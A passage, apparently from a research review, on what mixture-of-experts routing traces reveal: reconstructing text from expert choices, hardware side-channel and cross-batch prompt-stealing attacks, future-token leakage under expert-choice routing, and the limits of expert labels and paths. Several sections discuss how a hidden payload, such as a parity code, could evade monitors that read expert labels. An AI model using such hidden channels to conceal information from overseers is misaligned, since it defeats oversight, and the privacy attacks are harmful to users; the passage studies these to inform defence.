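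*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests with several languages. It finds that models route tokens in language-specific ways in their early and late layers, while the routes for different languages are much more alike in the middle layers. This would fit a change in routing behavior partway through the network, although the two findings rest on different measurements.

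The estimates for pairs of layers are much less reliable than those for single layers. Two layers have about 1.3 billion possible pairs of selections, over ten times the number of tokens in the training set. Most pairs can therefore occur only a few times or never, and such sparse counts tend to make two variables look more closely related than they are. Nuriyev and Kulp use the results mainly for qualitative comparison.

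A map of pairs would not reveal a parity-type payload either, because the two choices that together reveal the secret bit are independent of each other. Finding such a payload requires testing combinations of layers against a property of the text, but the map compares layers only with each other.

### Noise in the trace

Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a fraction of the recorded experts with random ones to simulate an outsider who gets some of the expert choices wrong. Accuracy fell as they replaced more experts, but they could still reconstruct some of the text.

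A decoder should tolerate some replaced entries if the layers carry overlapping information. With 10% of the entries replaced, a token has less than a one in ten thousand chance of keeping all 96 of its entries, but it keeps about 86 on average. A decoder that has learned which experts usually run together can give less weight to entries that don't fit the pattern.

A token's identity leaves partial clues in many places, which makes the text both easy to recover and poorly concealed. A secret bit that depends on all 24 layers at once lacks this redundancy.

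The paper lists several possible defences, such as evening out the experts' workloads, adding dummy computation, adding noise to the routing and renumbering the experts from time to time. It does not measure their drawbacks. Renumbering would not change the amount of computation, and it would make an existing decoder useless until someone worked out the new numbers. But tokens that shared a route would still share one, and an observer with enough traces could use that to start working out the new numbers.

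### How far the result reaches

The passages were short. Nuriyev and Kulp report that the transformer can recover useful information from longer ones, but they have not systematically measured how accuracy changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens. They expect longer contexts to increase ambiguity.

All the results also assume that the observer sees every layer. A company that hosts only a few layers of a shared model would see much less, and how much text it could recover is unknown, because testing this requires training a new decoder for each set of layers. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered prompts and responses almost completely from a record of which of 100 first-layer neurons had been active. This suggests that a small part of such a record can be enough, but the study used single neurons in models of a different design, so the same may not be true of experts.

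To train the decoder, an observer must also collect pairs of text and trace from the same model or a closely related one, which is easy with open weights and may be hard otherwise. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. It probably would not without retraining, because expert 17 in one model has no particular connection with expert 17 in another.

An average over all tokens can also mislead, because common words dominate it. OpenWebText was chosen partly because it contains some passwords and access keys. Their characters are hard to guess from context, so a decoder's accuracy on them could be much lower than 91.2%.

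Nuriyev and Kulp took their traces directly from the model. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that expert choices can also leak through the hardware, and reports a 92.8% success rate in reconstructing a model's responses. Prompts are better protected than responses in one way. While a model processes a prompt, the hardware handles many tokens together, and according to Ding and colleagues a spy then learns only how many tokens each expert received. The traces in the gpt-oss-20b experiment list the experts for each token separately, even though the model was only processing input, so such an eavesdropper could not obtain them.

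### Whether anything is hidden

The decoder recovers only text that the model was given, and no one hid a message in the expert choices. The experiment shows that the expert choices of an ordinarily trained model together carry a lot of information. It gives no evidence that the model uses these choices to conceal anything, or that its later layers decode them.

It also leaves open how much of this information the expert labels would miss. A single label such as "punctuation" leaves many possible tokens, but the labels of all 96 experts that process a token might together narrow them down considerably. Nobody has measured how many tokens a person or a program could recover from the labels alone, so it is unknown how much of the 91.2% the labels explain.

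The 28-point gap between the two decoders cannot substitute for Anwar and colleagues' test for steganography, which requires a sentinel that lacks the code but is about as capable as the receiver. The single-token decoder is a weaker network than the transformer and receives less of the trace. A fairer sentinel would be a second transformer that receives the whole trace but was never trained on traces paired with text. Without those pairs, it could not match expert numbers to words, so the pairs serve as a kind of codebook. However, anyone can make that codebook for an open model by running the model on many web pages.

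A better candidate for a hidden payload is a property that can't be worked out from the text itself. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether a given text was in the data used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose. Neither the text alone nor a label such as "computer code" is enough to determine this. They tested three other mixture-of-experts models on three kinds of text, first with only signals from the model's output and then with a count of how often each expert ran.

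The counts helped in all nine combinations. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the texts outside the fine-tuning data, the counts raised the share of fine-tuning texts it correctly flagged by 2.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The largest gain was from 67.3% to 77.7%, for LLaMA-MoE-v2 on code from GitHub. Most of the signal was already in the outputs.

The router did not have to learn anything for this to happen. In a test on OLMoE, another of the models, Tan and colleagues kept the router's weights fixed during fine-tuning, and the routing record, which here included probabilities, added 9.0 points instead of 8.4. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the vectors the router takes as input, so part of the change appears in its output. The signal was also spread across many experts. The gain in OLMoE fell from 8.4 points to 1.8 when the record covered only the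 most heavily used expert, and to 6.4 when it covered the 32 most heavily used. This suggests that many weak clues add up, as they do for the text itself in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. A patient observer could find some of these clues by checking experts one at a time.

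## Expert-choice routing: models that read future tokens from the assignment

Under token-choice routing, a token's experts depend only on its own vector, so a language model gains little by reading its own routes. Under expert-choice routing, they also depend on the other tokens in the pool, so the assignment can give a token information that its own vector lacks. Some of that information is about later words in the text, which the model is trained to predict. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Lean Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University reported strong evidence that a model had learned to use this information.

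### How a later token displaces an earlier one

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, proposed the method mainly to spread the work evenly. In token-choice models they had seen some experts run 20% to 40% over capacity, which leaves many tokens unprocessed. They instead give every expert a fixed quota of

k = n c / e

tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the pool, c the average number of experts per token and e the number of experts. With 512 tokens, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes its 64 highest-scoring tokens. A token may end up with several experts or with none. In their tests, a model trained this way needed less than half as many steps to predict text as well as one that sent each token to its two best experts.

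A pool of four tokens is enough to show the side effect. Suppose an expert has a quota of two, and the first three tokens score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375. If the fourth token scores 0.3125, the expert selects the first and third. If the fourth scores 0.4375, the expert selects the first and fourth instead. The third token and all the text before it are the same in both cases, but the layer adds the expert's output to the third token's vector only in the first case. Later layers can detect this difference.

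Language models of this kind learn by predicting the next token at every position. Their attention blocks let each token draw only on earlier ones, because otherwise the model would have access to the token it is predicting. Expert choice can get around this restriction. The model has to predict the fourth token from the third token's vector, and whether the third token kept its place with an expert is a clue to the fourth.

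Expert labels would not reveal the clue. Suppose the expert's label is "punctuation" and the third token is a comma that the expert did not take. Someone reading the trace would naturally guess that the reason was something about this comma or the words before it. Even an accurate label describes only the tokens the expert prefers and leaves out the competition for places.

### Counting the possible assignments

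Wang and colleagues first ask how much an assignment could carry. Let the pool have T tokens and the layer N experts, and let each token get K experts on average. Each expert then takes a share R = K/N of the pool, or RT tokens, and can choose them in C(T, RT) ways. The N experts choose separately, so one layer's assignment can carry at most

N log₂ C(T, RT) / T bits per token.

A simpler expression gives a floor under this limit. Writing m for RT, the number of choices is a product of m fractions:

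C(T, m) = T/m × (T−1)/(m−1) × … × (T−m+1)/1.

None of them is smaller than the first, T/m, which equals 1/R. Each is therefore larger than (1−R)/R, and the whole product is larger than (1−R)/R raised to the power RT. Putting this into the limit gives more than

N × RT × log₂((1−R)/R) / T = K log₂((1−R)/R) bits per token and layer.

For a model that uses 2 of 16 experts on average, R is 1/8 and (1−R)/R is 7. The formula gives 2 × log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits per token over nine layers. With the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens that Wang and colleagues use in their main experiments, identifying the next token takes only 15 bits.

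The 50 bits are a lower bound on the counting limit, which for this example is about 78 bits per token in a large pool. Neither number shows whether a trained model uses that capacity.

### The pool-size experiment

To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using expert choice with pools of three sizes: 8,192 tokens (four training sequences), 2,048 tokens (one sequence) and 512 tokens (a quarter of a sequence). They expected leakage to be easiest to see in the smallest pool, where each token competes with its close neighbours in the text.

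The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell abnormally, by about 10%, with the pool of 512. Wang and colleagues then shuffled the tokens across pools before the experts chose, so that each token competed mostly with tokens from other pools. They write in the main text that this mitigated the drop, but in the caption to the loss curves that it eliminated the drop.

Capacity alone can't explain the drop, because capacity per token is almost the same for all three pool sizes. Even if the expert assignments contain information about the next token, it affects the loss only if the model uses it in its predictions.

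Shuffling rules out most of the other explanations, such as that small pools help training by forcing each expert to work on every stretch of text. It mainly changes which tokens compete with each other, and leaves the pool size, the quotas and the number of possible assignments the same. It isn't a perfectly clean control, because it also spreads each expert's quota over more of the text. The simplest reading is that the model used the competition for places between neighbouring tokens to predict what came next.

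The larger model probably used only a small part of the 50 available bits. One of the 1-billion-parameter models in the same paper had a loss of about 3.2 bits per token. If the larger model's loss was similar, a 10% drop would be about 0.3 bits per token, less than 1% of the 50.

The experiment does not show how the expert assignments encoded information about future tokens. Nobody has reported which experts or layers carried it, or whether it could be read from single assignments or only from combinations. Training rewarded only good predictions, so nothing in it favored concealment. Still, the experiment is a rare case in which ordinary language-model training appears to have made expert assignments carry information that the model's own later layers use.

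The gain is useless in practice because the later tokens do not exist yet when the model generates text. Wang and colleagues call the leakage fatal because it destroys a model's ability to generalise and makes its measured loss unreliable.

### All the news passes through one number

An expert selects every token whose score reaches a cutoff, which is the k-th highest score in the pool. A token's vector already determines its own score, so whether the token is selected shows only whether the cutoff is above that score. One expert's selection therefore adds information about later tokens only through the cutoff, whereas the count above treats every possible assignment as a separate message.

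Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, use this observation to define leakage more strictly. They consider an algorithm that has to reproduce an expert's selection from left to right, deciding on each token from only the scores up to that point. To get every decision right, the algorithm needs advice based on the whole pool. They define leakage as the length of the shortest advice that always works.

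More formally, let r₁, …, r_T be the tokens' scores, and let z_t be 1 if the expert takes token t and 0 if it does not. The advice A is a label that the colleague computes from all the scores. It is sufficient if there are fixed rules g₁, …, g_T such that, for every sequence of scores and every t,

z_t = g_t(r₁, …, r_t, A).

The leakage, in bits, is log₂ of the smallest number of different labels needed. If a selection depends only on the past, one label is enough and the leakage is zero.

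It follows that if the computer stores the cutoff in b bits, the expert leaks at most b bits over the whole pool, however many tokens the pool has. To prove this, suppose the colleague writes down the cutoff. The clerk can then compare each score with the cutoff as the score arrives, and a b-bit number has at most 2ᵇ values.

The example with 2 of 16 experts over nine layers has 144 cutoffs, which come to 2,304 bits per pool at 16 bits each. This total covers all nine layers, even though the scores in later layers depend on the selections in earlier ones. Someone who knew all 144 cutoffs could run the entire model from left to right and get the same assignments. Dividing the total by the pool size gives the limits per token.

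| Pool size, in tokens | Counting limit, in bits per token | Limit with 16-bit cutoffs, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 77 | 4.5 |
| 2,048 | 78 | 1.1 |
| 8,192 | 78 | 0.3 |

The new limits fit the pool-size experiment much better than the counting limit, which doesn't explain why a small pool should leak more than a large one. With a fixed number of bits per pool, a small pool has more bits for each token. The estimated 0.3 bits of use at 512 tokens is also well under the limit of 4.5.

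These are only upper limits. At 2,048 tokens the model had 1.1 bits per token available, but Wang and colleagues report no abnormal drop there, probably in part because a single token moves the cutoff less when it has more competitors. Sun and colleagues note that the cutoff's variation from pool to pool shrinks with the square root of the pool size, so it should vary about a quarter as much in a pool of 8,192 as in a pool of 512. A cutoff that hardly changes carries little information, no matter how many digits the computer stores. The bits may also be about any token in the pool, and most of those tokens don't help predict the next one.

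The proof does not cover ties. With 16-bit numbers, several tokens can tie at the cutoff when the quota has room for only some of them. If the software takes tied tokens in order of position, the advice must also include how many to take. That adds at most 6 bits per expert for a quota of 64 and 10 bits for a quota of 1,024. The limits would rise to about 6.2 bits per token at 512 tokens and 0.5 at 8,192, which doesn't change the conclusion.

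Training runs by Sun and colleagues also suggest that pools of about 2,000 tokens leak little. They trained a model with 575 million parameters using expert choice with pools of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, then evaluated it with fixed cutoffs, which let in no future information. With the smallest pool, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation. With the largest, it was 2.840 in training and 2.843 in evaluation. Leakage could produce the larger gap, because a model that relied on future tokens would do worse without them. But the smallest pool also had the highest training loss, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues saw at 512 tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to noise, since a small pool gives an unreliable estimate of the right cutoff. Even if leakage explained the whole gap, it would amount to only about 0.05 bits per token.

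### What unlimited precision would allow

Sun and colleagues show that an expert can reach the counting limit with scores that work like a binary search, if its cutoff has unlimited precision.

Let the cutoff be an unknown number between 0 and 1. The first token scores 0.5. If the expert takes it, the cutoff is at most 0.5, and otherwise it is higher. Every later token scores the midpoint of the remaining range, so each decision to take or reject a token halves that range.

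The four-token pool described earlier follows this scheme. The expert takes the first token, which scores 0.5, so the cutoff is at or below 0.5. It does not take the second, which scores 0.25, so the cutoff is above 0.25. The third token scores 0.375, halfway between the two, and whether the expert takes it depends entirely on the fourth token.

Any selection that fills the quota can arise this way, and each needs its own advice. Two different selections first disagree at some token, and the scores up to and including that token are identical in both cases. If the advice were also the same, the clerk would make the same decision both times, and one of the two would be wrong. The advice therefore needs C(T, k) labels, one for each possible selection, or log₂ C(T, k) bits per expert. The pool of four with a quota of two has six possible selections, so the advice takes about 2.6 bits. Summing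 log₂ C(T, k) over the experts gives the counting limit again.

A real computer using 16-bit numbers soon runs out of new midpoints. A trained router would also have to produce exactly the right scores, and no experiment has shown one doing anything similar.

Sun and colleagues write that the total grows as O(N log N), where N is the number of tokens in the pool. For a fixed share R, it grows only linearly. A pool of N tokens has 2ᴺ subsets, so one expert's selection can carry at most N bits, or about 0.54 N when R is 1/8. This is why the counting limit per token in the table stays almost the same across pool sizes.

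### What language models do instead

Even without leakage, expert choice is poorly suited to generating text one token at a time. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, give the example of a training run in which the experts choose from 128,000 tokens at once. During generation, they can choose only from the one new token of each text in the batch. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) calls this a mismatch between training and inference, because the model has learned to rely on information that is missing at inference.

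Most language models that generate text from left to right avoid the problem by using token choice. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* explains that joint selection over a batch never replaced it because token choice suits step-by-step generation better. Patel and colleagues believe Meta began training Llama 4 Behemoth with expert choice and switched to token choice partway through. They think the switch left the model noticeably worse than one trained with token choice from the start. This is an industry newsletter's account of a training run inside Meta, so it is weak evidence.

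Token choice brings back the uneven loads that expert choice was meant to prevent. Besides the usual penalty for uneven loads, developers can use a method that Wang and colleagues propose in the same paper as their leakage experiment. It adds a bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After every batch, the training software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4% above average with this method and 72% above average with the penalty. The model's predictions were also slightly better with this method.

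Wang and colleagues update the bias using only the loads from earlier batches, because a bias that reacted to the current text would depend on that text's later tokens and could leak information about them, as expert choice does.

Limits on how many tokens an expert may process can also make one token's treatment depend on others. If an expert has too many tokens and the system keeps those with the highest scores, a later token can push out an earlier one. Dropless routing prevents this by processing every token, however uneven the load. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found in more than 2,000 training runs that dropless routing also improved the models slightly but consistently.

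Other researchers keep expert choice and try to make it causal, so that each selection doesn't depend on later tokens. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a model in which a router selects the highest-scoring tokens to go through a block, and the rest skip it. During training, the router selects from the whole sequence. For generation, the researchers tried two substitutes that don't need later tokens. One is an extra loss that trains the router to score selected tokens above 0.5 and the rest below. The other is a small separate network that predicts whether a token would have been selected.

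Expert Threshold routing, the title method of Sun and colleagues' paper, fixes the cutoff in advance. Each expert keeps a running average of its cutoffs from earlier batches, with the latest batch given a weight of one in a thousand. The expert processes a token if the token's score exceeds this average. Since the current text doesn't affect the cutoff, routing a token requires no information about later tokens, and the leakage is zero. An expert's load varies from batch to batch but stays close to the target on average.

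Sun and colleagues make two exceptions during training. For the first 4,000 steps they use ordinary expert choice, because the averages need time to settle. They also cap each expert at one and a half times its expected load and require it to process at least half of that load. When either limit applies, a token's assignment again depends on other tokens, though this rarely happened after the first 4,000 steps. In their largest test, with 2.4 billion parameters, the method reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for token choice. That model is small by current standards, and whether the advantage holds at full scale is not yet known.

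Another approach lets the experts choose among the current tokens of different texts. This keeps each text causal but makes its routes depend on the rest of the batch. Pooling tokens this way can also leak one user's text to another user in the same batch, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*.

A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and refines all its positions over several passes, so every token may draw on those after it. Expert choice therefore reveals nothing that attention could not supply directly. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* tests expert choice in such models, where the main worry is that no expert may choose some tokens. In the middle layers of a model with 8 billion parameters and a fixed quota, this happened to fewer than 1.1% of tokens, and a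 shared expert still processed them.

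## Expert labels, expert paths and what the labels leave out

The examples so far assumed that a short label, such as "punctuation", described each expert accurately. In real models, an accurate label is usually a list of unrelated things. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b processes words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister". It also processes code and mathematical notation, the last pieces of brand names, and words for electronic components, such as diodes. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) picked this expert at random to illustrate their labelling method in *RouterInterp*, and they argue that experts in general are like it.

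### Labels that are lists

Lasy and colleagues compare two ways a layer's experts could divide up the different kinds of content in text. Under domain specialisation, an expert handles related content, such as diseases, drugs and anatomy. Under superposed specialisation, it handles several narrow features that are unrelated to each other.

Lasy and colleagues find the narrow features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions from a large stock. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing. For gpt-oss-20b the stock has 131,072 directions, or features, per layer. The researchers took the 20 features that best predicted each expert in layer 20, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average,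 compared with about 16.6 for random features, so the experts have some coherence, but not much.

Lasy and colleagues assume that domain specialisation would confine an expert to one of the 50 clusters. That is too strict, since a broad subject like medicine could easily fill several. The descriptions are better evidence. One expert, for instance, runs on both C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

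Their method labels an expert using its 45 most influential features. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. A language model turns these into one description. Another language model then uses the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that the expert processed. Two human raters who did the same task on 150 examples agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86%.

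The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of picked passages that were right) with recall (the share of right passages that were picked). On gpt-oss-20b the labels scored 0.492, about 65% higher than the 0.299 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert. Abstracts of earlier versions of *RouterInterp* gave the gain as 77% (ICLR listing) and 57% (ICML listing), so its size is less certain than the fact that the labels do better. The gain is 18% over the best alternatives that also let a language model write the description.

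A score of 0.49 still leaves most of the routing unexplained. In one version of the test, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64. Out of 100 passages, about 15 belong to the expert. The label would match about 20 passages, including about 10 of those 15, and miss the other 5. Without the label, the uncertainty about whether a passage belongs to the expert is 0.61 bits, the entropy of a 15% chance. Knowing whether the label matches lowers it to about 0.49 bits, so the label accounts for roughly a fifth of the uncertainty. This figure is rough because it treats every expert as average.

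Part of the loss comes from putting features into words. In a related test on single tokens in layer 12, a simple classifier that used all the active features directly reached an F1 score of 0.73, but only 0.27 when Lasy and colleagues limited it to eight active features per token. Routing apparently depends on many small clues, most of which don't fit in a label short enough to read.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They describe the experts in late layers as narrow task experts, for tasks such as closing a bracket in LaTeX (a typesetting language). Such an expert may receive tokens from text on any subject, but it consistently promotes the same few words in the model's output. According to Lasy and colleagues, these labels scored above 0.8 for most experts, but on an easier test. Half the passages were positive, and these came from the cases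 where the expert was most active. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on that test and 0.26 on the one with 15 positives in 100.

Both results can be true, since an expert may be consistent in its strongest cases but mixed across all the tokens it processes. The mixed result matters more for hidden information because the routing trace lists an expert whether its effect on the token was strong or weak.

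### Why unrelated things share an expert

A linear router can easily produce such mixtures. An expert's score is the dot product of the token's vector with that expert's row in the router's matrix. Suppose one unit vector stands for injuries and another, at right angles to it, for electronic components. If the expert's row is the sum of the two, a token with either feature alone scores 1, and a token with neither scores 0.

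Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour this. Injuries and diodes rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both without mixing them up. The penalty on uneven use may also contribute, because it pushes the router to use every expert even when a training batch covers only a few subjects. The router can only do that by spreading each subject over many experts, so several experts in a layer would have the same subject on their lists.

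Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace specialisation back to the geometry of the hidden states, which is another name for the vectors inside the model. Because the router is a matrix P, two tokens with vectors x and y get score lists that differ by at most

‖Px − Py‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖x − y‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. (Their own bound is tighter, because it mainly considers the directions in which the data vary most.) Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. The reverse does not hold, since two distant vectors can differ only in directions that the router ignores. The researchers found this pattern in five models. Close vectors had similar scores, and distant ones had either similar or different scores.

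They also prove, for a simplified case, how load balancing affects this geometry. If each vector is written as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ is particular to one, a router that minimises the load-balancing penalty gives μ the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which are highest, so μ doesn't affect the choice. They found that the router suppressed the common direction in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, but not in a model balanced without one. They think this effect may help explain a result in *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). When the penalty was applied to small batches of text instead of large ones, the model lost its specialisation and used the same experts for texts on different subjects. That result supports Lasy and colleagues' argument about the penalty, since a small batch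 covers few subjects.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found several cases where the resulting groups do not match human categories. They ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as two solutions to different problems by the same writer. A writer's habits apparently affect the choice of experts as much as the mathematics does.

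In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, but their routes diverged once it began to write its answer. The researchers suspect that these layers prepare the opening of the answer, which is much the same for every prompt. Labels based on texts that a model reads, such as those Lasy and colleagues derived from an existing collection, may therefore fail for texts that it writes.

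The two accounts are compatible, since an expert whose row adds up two unrelated directions can give similar scores to distant vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more pessimistic about labels, though, because they consider explaining the experts at least as hard as explaining the hidden states.

### Experts built to have one meaning

Another response is to design experts that are simple enough to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) uses rank-1 experts, each of which reads one direction of the token's vector and writes one direction back. Each of the model's eight layers has 1,024 of these experts. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts at the smallest angle to the token.

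An expert's label lists the ten words it promotes most, found by comparing the direction it writes with the model's vocabulary. One expert's list includes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Another's includes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

They call these experts monosemantic by construction, meaning that each has a single meaning, but when they inspected all 8,192, they found that 65% were moderately polysemantic, mixing several things. About 15% had ten words from one clear category, another 8% read one concept and wrote a different one, and about 12% absorbed very common words and stray symbols. A single direction can carry more than one meaning, as the sum of the injury and component directions did.

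The clear labels predict what the experts do. Pushing the router towards the expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words also had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts.

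These models have at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the result may not hold for large models. Even an accurate label describes only one expert. With more than a thousand experts per layer, the models also allow far more combinations of experts than gpt-oss-20b does.

### The part of the vector that the router can read

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue that the single expert is the wrong thing to label. They first separate the part of a token's vector that can affect the router's choice from the rest.

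A router with two experts, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), gives the vector (3, 1, 7) scores of 3 and 2. Replacing the 7 with any other number changes neither score, so the visible part of the vector is (3, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 7).

Real routers do not line up with the axes like this, but singular value decomposition finds the right directions. It writes the router's matrix R as

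R = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together cover everything the router reads. Σ holds the strength of each direction, and U turns the result into scores for the experts. For a token's vector h, the two parts are

h_vis = V Vᵀ h and h_blind = h − V Vᵀ h.

Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, R h_blind = U Σ Vᵀh − U Σ VᵀV Vᵀh = 0, so the blind part adds nothing to any score. In gpt-oss-20b, the router has 32 rows and takes a vector of 2,880 numbers, so the visible part spans at most 32 dimensions and the blind part at least 2,848.

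The converse of the guarantee does not hold, because a visible direction that raised all the scores equally would not change the choice, as with the common direction μ. The chosen experts also receive both the visible and the invisible parts, and the next layer has its own router, whose scores may depend on what was invisible to this one.

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. For each part, they trained simple classifiers to predict the top-scoring expert at the same layer and at the next one.

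| Part of the vector | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the signal behind the routing changes from layer to layer. The visible part predicts the next expert with 35% accuracy, which is low beside 99% but well above the 3% or so expected from random guessing among 32 experts. They therefore go too far when they write that the visible part has almost no information about the next expert. The blind part predicts the current layer's expert with 67% accuracy even though it cannot influence that choice, so it must be correlated with the visible part.

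They attribute the change to each layer's experts turning blind content into the signal that the next router reads. The table alone does not establish this, because the test uses the vector before the experts process it. That vector already contains much of the information about the next choice, and the next router could simply read different directions.

*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that earlier experts affect later routing. The study split each expert's score into contributions from earlier parts of the model. Adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the choice, so the study measured each part's influence by how much its contribution varied between experts. After the first few layers, the output of earlier experts usually had more influence than that of the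 attention blocks. Some layers affected routing in many later ones, so the choices along a token's route are not independent.

Ye and colleagues also looked for the token's language, identity and position in each part. In the middle layers, all three were mainly in the blind part, with little in the visible part. This fits the finding in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that different languages take similar routes in the middle of a model. It is also consistent with the recovery of text from the routes of gpt-oss-20b, since that decoder used all 24 layers and four experts at each.

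### What tokens on the same path have in common

An expert path is the sequence of top-scoring experts that a token visits over a range of layers. Ye and colleagues recorded the paths of about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, and grouped the tokens that followed the same nine-expert path.

The groups that Ye and colleagues show are easy to describe. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third contains Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo. They write that thousands of other groups are similarly coherent, but they give no score for the exact paths as a whole. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* reports similar patterns in its own models, where some paths mainly process punctuation and others process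 people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. This also happened under ordinary routing, without the paper's proposed constraint.

To find out where the order comes from, Ye and colleagues sorted the visible parts of the vectors at each layer into 32 clusters of similar vectors, then grouped the tokens that were in the same cluster at all nine layers. They did the same for the blind parts and for the whole vectors. They sampled 100 groups from each of the three sets, dropped the few that an automated scorer rated unreadable, and counted the different tokens among ten members of each remaining group.

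The groups from the visible part had 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector. A typical group from the blind part was one word repeated ten times. Such a group is easy to read, and at least 95% of the groups of every kind passed the screening. The visible part differs from the others because its groups bring together different words with a similar function.

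These numbers describe clusters of vectors, not expert choices. A cluster assignment uses the position of the whole visible part, while a path records only which expert ranked first. The result supports the claim about paths indirectly, by showing that the signal behind the routing is organised by function.

### One colon, three paths

Ye and colleagues' clearest example is the colon in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had language models write varied texts in which the colon marks a type in program code (as in "a: int"), introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes (as in "09:30"). They then plotted the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers. The paths form visibly different bundles for the three roles, even though the token is identical in every case.

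A path can be clearer than the individual experts on it. For example, suppose the three roles are equally common and two layers route them as follows.

| Role of the colon | Expert at one layer | Expert at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a type | P | S |
| Introduces a list | Q | R |
| Separates hours from minutes | P | R |

Expert P handles both types and times, and expert R handles both lists and times, so a token that goes through P and then R can only be part of a time. The token's role (type, time or list) has an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Each layer's choice alone gives 0.92 bits, and the two together give all 1.58.

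Each choice here narrows the possibilities, unlike in the parity example, where each choice alone gave no information. A later layer that splits the possibilities differently narrows them further. If successive routers read different directions, mixed experts could produce clear paths in the same way.

How much the labels reveal depends on how detailed they are. If P were labeled "colons in types and times" and R "colons in lists and times", a reader could work out the colon's role by comparing the labels. If all four experts were labeled "punctuation", every label would be true but none would give the role. A path can specify what a colon does in its sentence while the label of each expert on it gives only a broad class or a list of alternatives. This makes paths easier to read than single experts, and it also makes the labels of single experts an incomplete record.

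The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Ye and colleagues don't report how well the path predicts the colon's role. Type annotations also occur only in code, while most introductory colons occur in ordinary prose, so the paths may partly reflect the kind of text.

More controlled tests gave similar results, though they measured shared experts, not whole paths. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences that use the same word in either the same sense or different senses. It also tested replacing one word in a sentence with a similar or a dissimilar one. In both tests, meaning had a statistically significant effect on the overlap in experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that "bank" shared only about 14% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" at the first routing step they measured.

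A list of short labels can omit information that the combination of expert choices carries, such as the role of a colon. This is not concealment, because anyone who has the text can see the colon's role, and training created no incentive to keep it out of the labels.

### Too many paths to label

If paths are the better unit, the obvious next step is to label the paths instead of the experts. For the nine layers that Ye and colleagues studied, the number of possible paths is

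32⁹ = 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion.

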